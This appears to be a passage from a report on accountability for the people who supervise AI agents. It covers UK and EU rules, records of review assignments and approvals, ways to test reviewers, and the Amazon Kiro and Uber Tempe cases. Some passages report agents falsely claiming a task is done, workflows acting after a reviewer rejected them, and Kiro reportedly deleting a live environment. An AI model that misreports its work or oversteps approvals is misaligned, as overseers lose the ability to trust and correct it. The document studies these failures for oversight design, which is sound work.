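When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought it was improving individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms had little reason to tell their regulator that its rules weren't working, and the survey couldn't show how the same people would have behaved without the rules.

Enforcement doesn't settle the matter either. Regulators have penalised few senior managers for failing to take reasonable steps, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove. The government still supports the principle, and HM Treasury's reforms are meant to give firms more flexibility while keeping accountability standards strong.

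There is decent evidence that firms can draw up these documents and keep them current for a decade, and that regulators can use them to identify who was in charge. The evidence that the documents prevent harm is much weaker.

#### Applying it to AI

British regulators have said repeatedly that the regime covers AI, but they have said little about what a senior manager has to do. The FCA's David Geale told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide by the recruitment firm FD Capital. In a report of 20 January 2026, the committee concluded that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI, as HFW's *AI in financial services* recounts. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that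 the request included guidance on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers.

That month the FCA also began a review of AI in retail finance under Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Burning Cost's *FCA long term AI review* (2026), a blog post on insurance pricing, says Mills asked what "reasonable steps" means when a firm's model includes outside components. The published review doesn't seem to have answered this. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) says the review found the framework sound but under strain as systems become more autonomous. CMS's *The Mills Review* adds that respondents wanted no new rules specifically for AI, and that how the reasonable-steps duty applies remained an open question.

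The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. As National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes them, senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and human oversight should be more than a box-ticking exercise. The best practical argument in the guidance for writing down responsibilities early is that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and rules added afterwards left gaps in accountability.

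But the guidance creates no new expectations. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees an AI model daily and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. A bank could answer both questions correctly and still give its supervisor 42 seconds per payment. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His complaint seems fair on the question of reasonable steps.

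Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The FCA also plans to develop a framework for agents in finance with industry and AI companies, which may provide more detail. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists the framework's topics as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. These overlap considerably with Singapore's.

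### An assignment record for the payments supervisor

An assignment record is written before deployment and states who supervises an agent, what they are responsible for, and which oversight resources they have. It works like a statement of responsibilities for someone much further down the organisation, and adds the quantities that the existing documents leave out.

If the company has moved its main checkpoint to changes of bank details, the supervisor's record could read as follows. Fields marked "new" in the last column are proposals, not requirements of the frameworks above.

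| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All changes to suppliers' bank details, and the 36 payments a day that a filter ranks as riskiest | Statements of responsibilities; IMDA's allocation of roles |
| Errors she must catch | A new account that the supplier has not confirmed by telephone; a payment that does not match its invoice and order | New |
| Errors she is not expected to catch | Errors in payments she does not review; false confirmation by a supplier's own staff; about one in seven of the errors in the payments she reviews | New |
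| Minutes per review | Ten for a change of bank details, four for a payment | Passi and Singh call for enough time; the figures are new |
| Maximum volume | 15 changes and 36 payments a day; anything above this waits | New |
| Evidence shown | The original email and the sender's history; the old and new accounts; the invoice and order | IMDA asks for useful context; the list is new |
| Powers | Reject, pause the agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, escalate, refuse work above the maximum | The EU AI Act's stop and override powers; the right to refuse is new |
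| Who bears what she cannot control | Finance director: staffing and unreviewed payments. IT manager: the filter and the screen | Senior Managers regime; PwC's use case owner |
| Acceptance or objection | Her signature, or her reasons for withholding it, with a copy to internal audit | ISO/IEC 42001's process for concerns; its use here is new |
| Events that reopen the record | See below | IMDA's triggers for reviewing changes, with additions |

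#### Scope and errors

The scope has to describe work the supervisor can recognise when it arrives. "Oversee the payments agent" would cover everything the agent does, including things she never sees. With the entry above, anyone can check whether she was responsible for reviewing a particular payment.

Each error the supervisor must catch should correspond to a check she can carry out, such as telephoning the supplier on the number in the original contract. If she is told only to "detect fraud", she could do everything right and still fail, but whether she made the call is a question of fact.

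The list of errors she isn't expected to catch will probably cause the most argument, because companies don't like to write down how often their controls fail. On the illustrative curve used to calculate her review times, even a careful four-minute check misses about one error in seven. Every missed error looks like carelessness unless the company has that figure for comparison. After a few months of results, the company could use it to distinguish, with some confidence, a supervisor who misses one error in seven from one who misses four in seven.

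#### Time, volume and evidence

Both kinds of review have to fit in the same day. Fifteen changes at ten minutes each and 36 payments at four minutes each take 294 minutes, or 70% of her 420, which leaves time for escalations, questions and breaks. A record that promised four minutes per payment without limiting the number of payments would be worthless, because the company could break the promise by sending more.

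The rule for work above the maximum is as important as the maximum itself. Here, that work waits for review. If the company would rather release it without review, someone other than the supervisor has to authorise that, and their name goes in the record.

The evidence field should name the documents and where they come from. If the entry is only "relevant information", the agent's own summary might count as evidence.

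#### What she cannot control

The supervisor reviews 36 of the day's 600 payments, so the other 564 go out without a human check. If the 36 contain five of the day's 12 errors, the finance director accepts at least seven errors a day by signing off on this arrangement. The director might decide that this is tolerable because most are duplicates that suppliers will refund, or might hire someone. Either way, a person with a budget has made the decision, and a later investigator can find out who.

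Nobody can list every possible failure, so the record also needs to name someone to answer for any it doesn't assign. This should be the finance director. If it were the supervisor, she would be responsible for every gap in the document, though she had the least power over what it contained.

Four versions of the $48,000 fraud show how these fields work together to identify who is responsible, which is a separate question from who bears the loss. If the forged change was among the day's 15 and the supervisor approved it without phoning the supplier, she answers for skipping a check she had the time and evidence to make. If it was the sixteenth and a manager released it to clear the backlog, the manager answers for releasing it. If the supervisor was misled because the screen left out the sender's address, the IT manager has to explain the omission. If she phoned and the supplier's own bookkeeper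 was part of the fraud, she did her job and the company suffered a loss it knew was possible.

#### Acceptance and objection

The supervisor should read the record before the agent goes live and either accept it or write down what is wrong with it. She might object that ten minutes is too short for overseas suppliers who rarely answer the telephone. The finance director would then have to change the figure or explain in writing why it stands. A copy of her objection goes to internal audit, because an objection that only her manager has seen can easily disappear.

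The company should take the supervisor's signature to show only that she received the record and understood what she was supposed to check. It is poor evidence that she thought the task was feasible, since she might have lost her job by refusing to sign.

#### Events that reopen the record

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a fresh review. It mentions updates to the model or its tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour or declining performance, and new legal requirements. For the payments record, a new version of the agent's language model would trigger a review, and so would buying another company with its own suppliers.

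Some triggers for reopening the record should concern the supervisor's working conditions as well as the agent. The company could reopen it whenever the queue exceeds the maximum on three days in a month, a missed error costs more than $10,000, or a new supervisor takes over. The supervisor should also be able to reopen it herself.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, because low override rates and short review times may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Short times may also mean that the company is sending them too much work. Comparing the workload with the recorded maximum helps show which explanation is more likely. If the supervisor averaged 90 seconds per payment, someone should raise it with her if 36 payments arrived each day, but with the finance director if 200 did.

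### Whether such documents only move blame downwards

Anyone who has had to sign a form saying they read a 60-page safety policy will suspect that the assignment record exists to shift blame onto the employee. The company writes it, the employee signs it because she needs the job, and after the fraud the company produces her signature. A record that listed only her duties would make it easier to turn her into a moral crumple zone, which Passi and Singh also call a "liability sponge".

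The record's usefulness depends largely on whether it includes the people above the supervisor. The company could write down its original arrangement honestly, including the roughly 8.5 errors it expects her to miss each day, and the finance director would have to sign it. A director who refused would have to change the arrangement, and one who signed could hardly claim afterwards to have relied on the supervisor to stop the fraud. Under the Senior Managers regime, regulators similarly start with the people who control budgets and ask what they did.

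Managers also keep records to protect themselves. The law firm HSF Kramer advises financial firms to be able to show how their senior managers take reasonable steps, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of firms are revisiting their frameworks for showing this. Evidence that a manager acted reasonably can easily become evidence against a subordinate, as the recruiter's training certificate might. The maximum volume is harder to use against a subordinate, because a director who exceeded it has broken their own signed promise.

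To make that protection effective, the company should agree not to rely on the supervisor's acceptance for any day when it exceeded the limits or didn't show her the listed evidence. It should also give her a copy she can keep if she leaves.

Even an honest record may not protect the supervisor. A company may record that she has four minutes to review each payment, then keep sending her 600 payments, too many to review at that pace. Only stored evidence of individual reviews will show the discrepancy. Newspapers and angry customers won't read the record before they decide whom to blame, and a court may give it little weight. No trial has tested records like this one, so the claim that they would change how managers staff reviews is a prediction. A company with several agents could test it by introducing the records for half of them and checking whether those agents' supervisors get more time,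 better evidence or smaller queues than the others. If they only get another form to sign, that would support the objection that the records are just paperwork.

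## Recording reviews and investigating missed errors

The payments company's ordinary log might hold three facts about the $48,000 payment: the supervisor's name, the time, and the word "approved". That identifies her, but nobody could tell from it whether she had a realistic chance of spotting the fraud. A review record stores the evidence of a single review in enough detail to judge it later. For this payment, with invented details, it could look like this:

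| | Bare log | Review record |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent proposed | Payment number | $48,000 to an existing supplier, at an account the agent had added two days earlier after receiving an email |
| What the screen showed her | – | Supplier, invoice, amount, new account number, and the agent's note: "Supplier has changed banks; details updated; low risk" |
| Time available | – | 42 seconds |
| Time used | – | 35 seconds |
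| Workload | – | Her 412th payment of the day, with 188 to go |
| Options | – | Approve or reject; no access to the email, no pause button |
| Decision and reason | Approved, 14:48 | Approved, 14:48; "matches invoice" |
| Effect | – | The bank sent the money at 14:52 |

### What the extra entries are for

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, object that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or which version of the rules applied. Their design saves a snapshot of the evidence, the reviewer's identity, the permitted decisions, the policy version and the times. It also saves the version of the software that drew the screen, so that an investigator can reproduce what the reviewer saw. A separate component holds the login for the final action and does not act without a matching record. They tested the design on 271,035 past decisions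 from code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that the design is feasible, but not that it works better than existing approval systems. The design leaves out the reviewer's workload, probably because they wanted to block unapproved actions rather than judge reviewers fairly.

The snapshot matters because people's decisions depend on the evidence they see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

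| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the volunteers, recruited through social media, had nothing at stake. But the fall from 55% to 32.5% is large enough that an investigator can't judge much about the person who clicked without knowing what was on the screen.

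Time and workload matter for a similar reason. The supervisor spent 35 seconds on a $48,000 payment, but she had 42 payments to review that afternoon. If she had had only five, the 35 seconds would be harder to defend. That time is also only how long the payment was on the screen, and she may have spent some of it reading an email from her manager.

Reasons take more time to collect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document a reason for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing. If each reason took ten seconds to type, 600 of them would take 100 minutes, nearly a quarter of the supervisor's day. The company could instead let her select the checks she made from a short menu and ask for a written reason only when bank details have changed. She might start clicking "matches invoice" out of habit, so the investigator should look for independent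 evidence of a check, such as an entry in the telephone log.

The last row of the record, the effect, is useful because an agent may not carry out the reviewer's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents act when a person approves and stop when a person rejects. Seven of 300 paired approvals remained unfinished. Worse, four publicly available workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, went ahead with the protected action after the reviewer had rejected it. A company that recorded only payments might blame a supervisor for a payment she had refused.

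Some entries will still be missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant entry. Inside a company, wishful guesses about what the supervisor must have seen shouldn't count for much. The company chose what to store, so if it didn't save what was on the supervisor's screen, it shouldn't assume that the screen showed a warning.

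### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

After the fraud, somebody will probably ask the agent why it changed the account. It may reply that the supplier confirmed the new details. Passi and Singh call this kind of questioning a poor, perhaps harmful, substitute for a proper audit. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported completing a task when the system's state showed that they hadn't.

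Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may have taken an action, validated it and supplied the confidence score, so evidence that looks separate can come from a single source.

The agent's account is still worth keeping, because the supervisor may have relied on it and an investigator can use it as a lead. If the agent claims that the supplier confirmed the change, the telephone system or mail server should have a record of the call or message. The investigator can test whether the forged email caused the change by running a copy of the agent on the same day's correspondence with and without the email, several times each because the agent's behaviour varies. If the copy makes the change only when the email is present, that is much better evidence than anything the agent writes about its motives.

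### What the EU AI Act requires organisations to log

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, so they would cover the recruitment agent but probably not the payments agent. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

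None of these purposes is to establish whether a reviewer had a fair chance to catch the error. *Article 12* comes closest for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. For the recruitment agent, it doesn't expressly require even the recruiter's name. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, since many serious failures come from confusion about roles or from the way people exercise oversight. It proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the system. That may be sound policy, but the argument about compliance relies on a generous reading of an article that mentions "events" and leaves the rest to interpretation.

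Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets how long providers must keep logs, and Article 26(6) (in the European Commission's text) does the same for deployers. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

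Six months is long enough for many errors to surface. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a working agent system in which people took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect incidents. But a rejected applicant may not learn for a year that an agent ranked her, and lawsuits can take longer. A company should at least suspend record deletion as soon as it suspects a missed error.

If the provider hosts the logs, the phrase "under its control" could also leave the deployer with nothing to keep. The provider has its own interest in what an investigation finds. Passi and Singh advise deployers to adopt an agent only if they get access to incident logs, the right to an independent assessment, and clear retention periods. These terms are much easier to get before signing than after a loss.

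### When records become surveillance

A record that could protect the supervisor also shows how long she spent on every decision that day. Her manager could use it to rank her against colleagues or to ask why she slowed down after lunch.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. Some described colleagues becoming more careful. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and one reported people altering information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and were describing their own workplaces, so the survey can't establish how common such behaviour is. Still, the reported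 tampering shows why a company should make its review records impossible to edit afterwards.

Chappidi and colleagues also discuss office attendance. Some employees who had to scan a badge at the office scanned it and went home, and Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. Supervisors can evade required review times in a similar way. A supervisor who must spend four minutes on each payment can leave it on the screen for that long while she does something else. The record would then be worse than useless, because it would make the review look careful.

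The company can reduce the temptation by separating the uses of the data. Managers would see team totals, such as the queue length and the average time per payment, which they need for staffing. Someone outside the supervisor's line of management would open her records only for a missed error or a scheduled audit. The supervisor could read her own records and add a comment. A manager with full access might notice sooner that a supervisor is struggling, but these limits give her less reason to change how she works just to look good in the records.

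### Testing review before an error causes harm

Many deployers depend on human checks whose accuracy they may never have measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently, and it calls for explicit tests of that ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends judging a human checkpoint by what actually happened rather than by the policy document. Its author's own approval queue, designed to reserve certain decisions for people, failed.

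The payments company can measure its supervisor's detection rate with the planted errors and audits already suggested for setting review times.

#### How much a small test can establish

Suppose the company plants 30 wrong payments over several weeks and the supervisor catches 12, or 40%. Her true detection rate could easily be higher or lower, since another 30 payments would give a somewhat different count. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

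(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.4), n is the number planted (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 25% to 58%. If the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones, she misses between five and nine of the day's 12.

That range is wide, but it rules out the 86% catch rate that the illustrative curve gives for a four-minute check. The company still can't tell whether she catches 30% or 50% of errors. If it planted 120 errors and she caught 48, the range would narrow to between 32% and 49%, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty. The formula also assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. If the company plants ten errors on one bad afternoon, it learns less than it would from ten independent trials.

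Her results for each kind of error may be more useful than the total. Suppose 20 of the planted payments didn't match their invoices and she caught 11, while another ten had forged bank details and she caught one. If the two kinds were equally easy to spot, she would do this badly on the forgeries only about one time in 50. More likely, the evidence of forgery wasn't on her screen, in which case telling her to concentrate wouldn't help.

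*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test AI systems' scientific judgement. The tester introduces one known error into a verified correct answer, then compares how the system performs under neutral instructions and when explicitly asked to look for errors. The company could test its supervisor the same way, giving her the same time and evidence in both conditions. If she catches 12 of 30 errors in ordinary work and 26 of 30 when she knows that a batch contains errors, she can recognise them but isn't expecting them. If she catches 12 both times, she probably lacks time or information.

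The score should also include how often supervisors approve correct payments, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Hossain and colleagues found that approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86% as reviewers saw more evidence. The company should also test the reject button by refusing a harmless payment and confirming with the bank that no money moved.

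Supervisors should know that the company plants errors, but not when. If the company uses the first results to discipline them, they will learn to look for tests, and the detection rate will no longer measure how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

### Investigating the $48,000 payment

The company first asks the bank to recall the money, stops the agent from changing more bank details, and checks the other recent changes. It also preserves the emails, the logs, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the software, because the provider could update the agent next week. Internal audit should lead the investigation, since the finance director and the IT manager both made decisions it will have to examine.

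#### Reconstructing the review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. The investigator can ask what was possible at 14:48 for each step.

The supervisor had one cue to monitor, the note that the supplier had changed banks. To assess the risk, she would have needed to know that a change of account is a common sign of fraud. But about 15 suppliers change their details each day, nearly all of them honestly, and the agent had labelled this change "low risk". She could approve the payment, or reject it without evidence and leave a supplier unpaid if she was wrong. She could also have telephoned the supplier, but a ten-minute call would have used up the time for 14 other payments. She could not intervene beyond this one payment.

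The investigator should talk to her too, because the record doesn't include what she noticed or what her colleagues normally do. It helps to assemble the record before the interview. Everyone now knows the email was forged, and people who know the outcome tend to remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

#### The substitution test

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, popularised the substitution test in the 1990s and credited it to Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors. The investigator asks whether a substitute with similar training and experience, facing the same situation without knowing the outcome, would have done the same thing. If the substitute probably would have, blaming the individual explains little and may draw attention away from the real problem.

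Investigators often do this in their heads, where hindsight can distort the answer. The company could instead run it as an experiment. It recruits 30 people who do similar work, hides the fraudulent payment in an ordinary batch, and divides them into three groups. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Conditions | People who stopped the payment |
|---|---|
| 42 seconds, the original screen | 2 of 10 |
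| Four minutes, the original screen | 3 of 10 |
| 42 seconds, with the old account and the sender's history on the screen | 8 of 10 |

Most competent peers would have approved the payment, so the supervisor's approval is poor evidence that she was careless. The other groups suggest that peers would have missed the error because they lacked facts. The extra facts made a large difference, while more time made no clear difference, since the gap between two and three is well within chance. The supervisor was short of time all day, which probably let other errors through, but on these results it doesn't explain this one.

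A small company won't have 30 payment clerks to spare. It could borrow a few from its accountants, or use the results of earlier tests in which it planted forged bank details for supervisors to catch during their normal work.

The test is weak when bad habits are common. If everyone in the department has stopped telephoning suppliers, even though a rule requires it and they have the time, each of them could truthfully claim that a colleague would have done the same. So the substitute has to be competent, not merely typical. An investigator who finds a whole team ignoring a check should ask who knew they were ignoring it and whether the check was ever workable.

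#### Tracing what she lacked

For each resource the supervisor lacked, somebody had decided that she would do without it, or had failed to decide anything.

- The IT manager chose what the approval screen would display, from what the provider's product could show. Did anyone ask for the original email, and did the provider refuse?
- The finance director approved the agent's permissions, which allowed it to change bank details without a telephone call. Had anyone warned that forged emails are a common way to steal from companies?
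- The finance director also gave one person 600 payments a day. This didn't cause the $48,000 loss, if the experiment is right, but it needs fixing before it causes another.
- Nobody gave her a pause button. It wouldn't have saved this payment, because she didn't suspect anything.

The investigation should apply the substitution test to these people too, or it would only shift the blame to more senior people. A finance director who inherited the arrangement last week is in a different position from one who received the supervisor's written complaint in March.

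An investigation could trace the causes of a missed error back indefinitely. For example, the director may have been short of staff because the board cut the budget. The investigation can reasonably stop at the people who had the authority to fix the problem and good reason to know about it.

#### Which kind of failure it was

Baum and colleagues' four failure types help distinguish the company's mistakes from the provider's. Any of the four could have caused the same loss.

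| Failure | What would have happened | Where to look | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company told the agent to keep bank details current and never mentioned confirmation | The written instructions | Whoever set the instructions |
| Translation | The company required confirmation, but the software treated a reply to the same email as enough | The instructions beside the agent's settings | The provider |
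| Compliance | The software held the right rule, and the agent recorded a call it never made | The agent's log beside the telephone log | The provider |
| Inspection | The logs showed unconfirmed changes for weeks and nobody read them | Records of past audits | Whoever had to inspect them, or the provider if nobody could have read them |

If the instructions contain no rule about confirmation, this is a specification failure, and the agent did roughly what the company had asked. There could also be an inspection failure if the log showed earlier unconfirmed changes. Baum and colleagues allow both the company and the provider to be fully answerable for the same harm, so the investigator needn't choose a single row.

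The scheme assumes that one person fills the whole human role, and Baum and colleagues explicitly leave out cases where an institution does. In the payments company, the finance director sets the permissions, the IT manager configures the software and the supervisor sees one payment at a time. An investigator who treats "the human" as a single party will naturally attribute an inspection failure to the supervisor, although nobody had asked her to read the logs. A translation failure isn't automatically the provider's either, since it may be the IT manager's if the company wrote its own settings.

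The company should then add the forged email to its planted errors. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports that a retrospective audit of incidents in its system would have prevented none of them, but could stop 87% from recurring. This is evidence from only one system, but it suggests that an investigation protects well against a repeat of the same fraud and poorly against new kinds.

### Just culture and blameless review

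An investigation into a missed error depends on the supervisor's honesty. She may be the only person who can explain, for example, that everyone approves changes to bank details after lunch without checking them, and she has little reason to volunteer this if she expects to be dismissed.

Aviation uses an approach called just culture. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it as a culture in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain unacceptable. Software companies developed a related practice, the blameless postmortem, in which the people involved in a failure describe what they did and why, and the review looks for changes to the system. In 2012, John Allspaw described how the online marketplace Etsy used it. A blameless postmortem only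 excludes punishment from the review itself, while just culture also requires a way to decide whose conduct was unacceptable.

A company that holds only blameless reviews can let careless supervisors off. A supervisor who approved 600 payments in 20 minutes and went home could sit through the review, talk about the system, and return to work the next day. Under just culture, she would face discipline, because the review record would show that she spent two seconds on each payment, left nearly seven hours unused, and was under no pressure to hurry. The supervisor who spent 35 of her 42 seconds on the fraudulent payment would be cleared by the same kind of evidence.

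There is some evidence that people report more of their mistakes when they are protected. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many mistakes had clearly gone unreported before the change, though the increase doesn't prove that flying became safer.

A less obvious objection is that blameless reviews protect managers. If every finding concerns "the system", nobody has to mention that the finance director ignored a written warning. The remedy is to apply the same standard at every level, so that knowingly leaving a supervisor unable to do her job counts as a serious violation, just as knowingly skipping a check does. But if the finance director decides what counts as a violation, staff will reasonably doubt that the standard applies to everyone.

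The company can help by having one person investigate and another decide on discipline, and by telling the supervisor before her interview what information the two will share. It shouldn't promise her protection it can't guarantee, because a court or regulator may be able to demand the records. If she spoke freely because her manager called the meeting blameless, her words could then be used against her.

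## Who gets blamed in practice

In the invented case, internal audit has a full record of the $48,000 payment and no stake in who gets blamed. After a real error, the first public explanation often comes from the company that set the supervisor's working conditions and sometimes also sells the agent.

### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending. Engineers had been using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

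The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account and Amazon's replies. Amazon argued its side in a blog post, and a spokesperson later gave GeekWire more details about a second incident.

| | *Financial Times* sources | Amazon | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | A customer-facing AWS system | Cost Explorer, in one region in mainland China | Yes |
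| How long it lasted | 13 hours | "Brief"; the blog post gives no figure | Unclear |
| What Kiro did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The blog post doesn't say | Unconfirmed |
| Safeguards | Kiro had the engineer's own permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | The engineer had broader permissions than expected; peer review became mandatory afterwards | Largely |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls | No |
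| A second AWS outage | Yes, involving another Amazon AI tool | No, it happened elsewhere in Amazon | No |

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But an agent's permissions largely determine how much it can do on its own, so a mistake in access control is also a mistake about autonomy. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. If the newspaper's sources are right, though, the agent chose to delete it, and an engineer trying to fix a small problem might well have done something else.

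The label "user error" also doesn't specify who was at fault. The engineer who ran Kiro may not be the person who misconfigured the permissions, and somebody else may have decided that such changes needed no second approval. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had also set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, changes the organisation's rules rather than one engineer's habits. Amazon named nobody, though it has an obvious interest in attributing the failure to user error, since customers might hesitate to buy an agent that deletes things by mistake.

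This may not strictly have been a missed error. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but hasn't said publicly whether it did so this time. An engineer may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, or nobody may have reviewed it.

#### The argument over sign-offs

In March 2026 a similar argument broke out over Amazon's online shop. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI among the factors behind recent outages, and said safeguards for these uses were "not yet fully established". The note also said junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's reporting that the reference to generative AI was gone from the note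 by the time of the meeting.

Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reported that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, which required two reviews before any change went live. Both accounts could be true if the two-review rule applied to every change, with or without AI involvement.

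The sign-off rule, if it existed, would have required senior engineers to supervise their colleagues' AI-assisted work. Several engineers had told the *Financial Times* that job cuts left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day, although Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages. Senior engineers in those units would have taken on the added duty of catching AI errors when they had less time to do it.

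Amazon confirmed that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In the same statement, it said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed an "engineering team user error" to do more damage than it should have.

These statements are hard to reconcile if "cause" means anything that contributed. The tool gave bad advice, somebody had left the wiki out of date, the engineer believed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. In its explanation, Amazon accepts some responsibility for the spread. But it calls the engineer's part an error and treats the tool's part as background, although the engineer may have had no way of knowing that the wiki was out of date.

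### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. Her job was much like supervising an AI agent, although the car was not an agent in the modern sense.

The most detailed public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal fault. According to the report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and stopped using her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also couldn't predict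 that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for a second, partly so that the operator could take over. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests because its radar might interfere with the test system.

Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

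#### What the investigators found about Uber

Uber's test cars originally carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record what the system did. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that a new tablet had made recording easier and that using one operator let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change also removed the backup a second person had provided and gave the remaining operator more to do.

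Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because managers usually checked only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash, after which it became evidence of what she did wrong. Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Routine checks of such recordings might have revealed this kind of lapse in time to retrain her or take her off the job.

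The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the collision. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's weak supervision of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was harsher about the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

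#### Who was prosecuted

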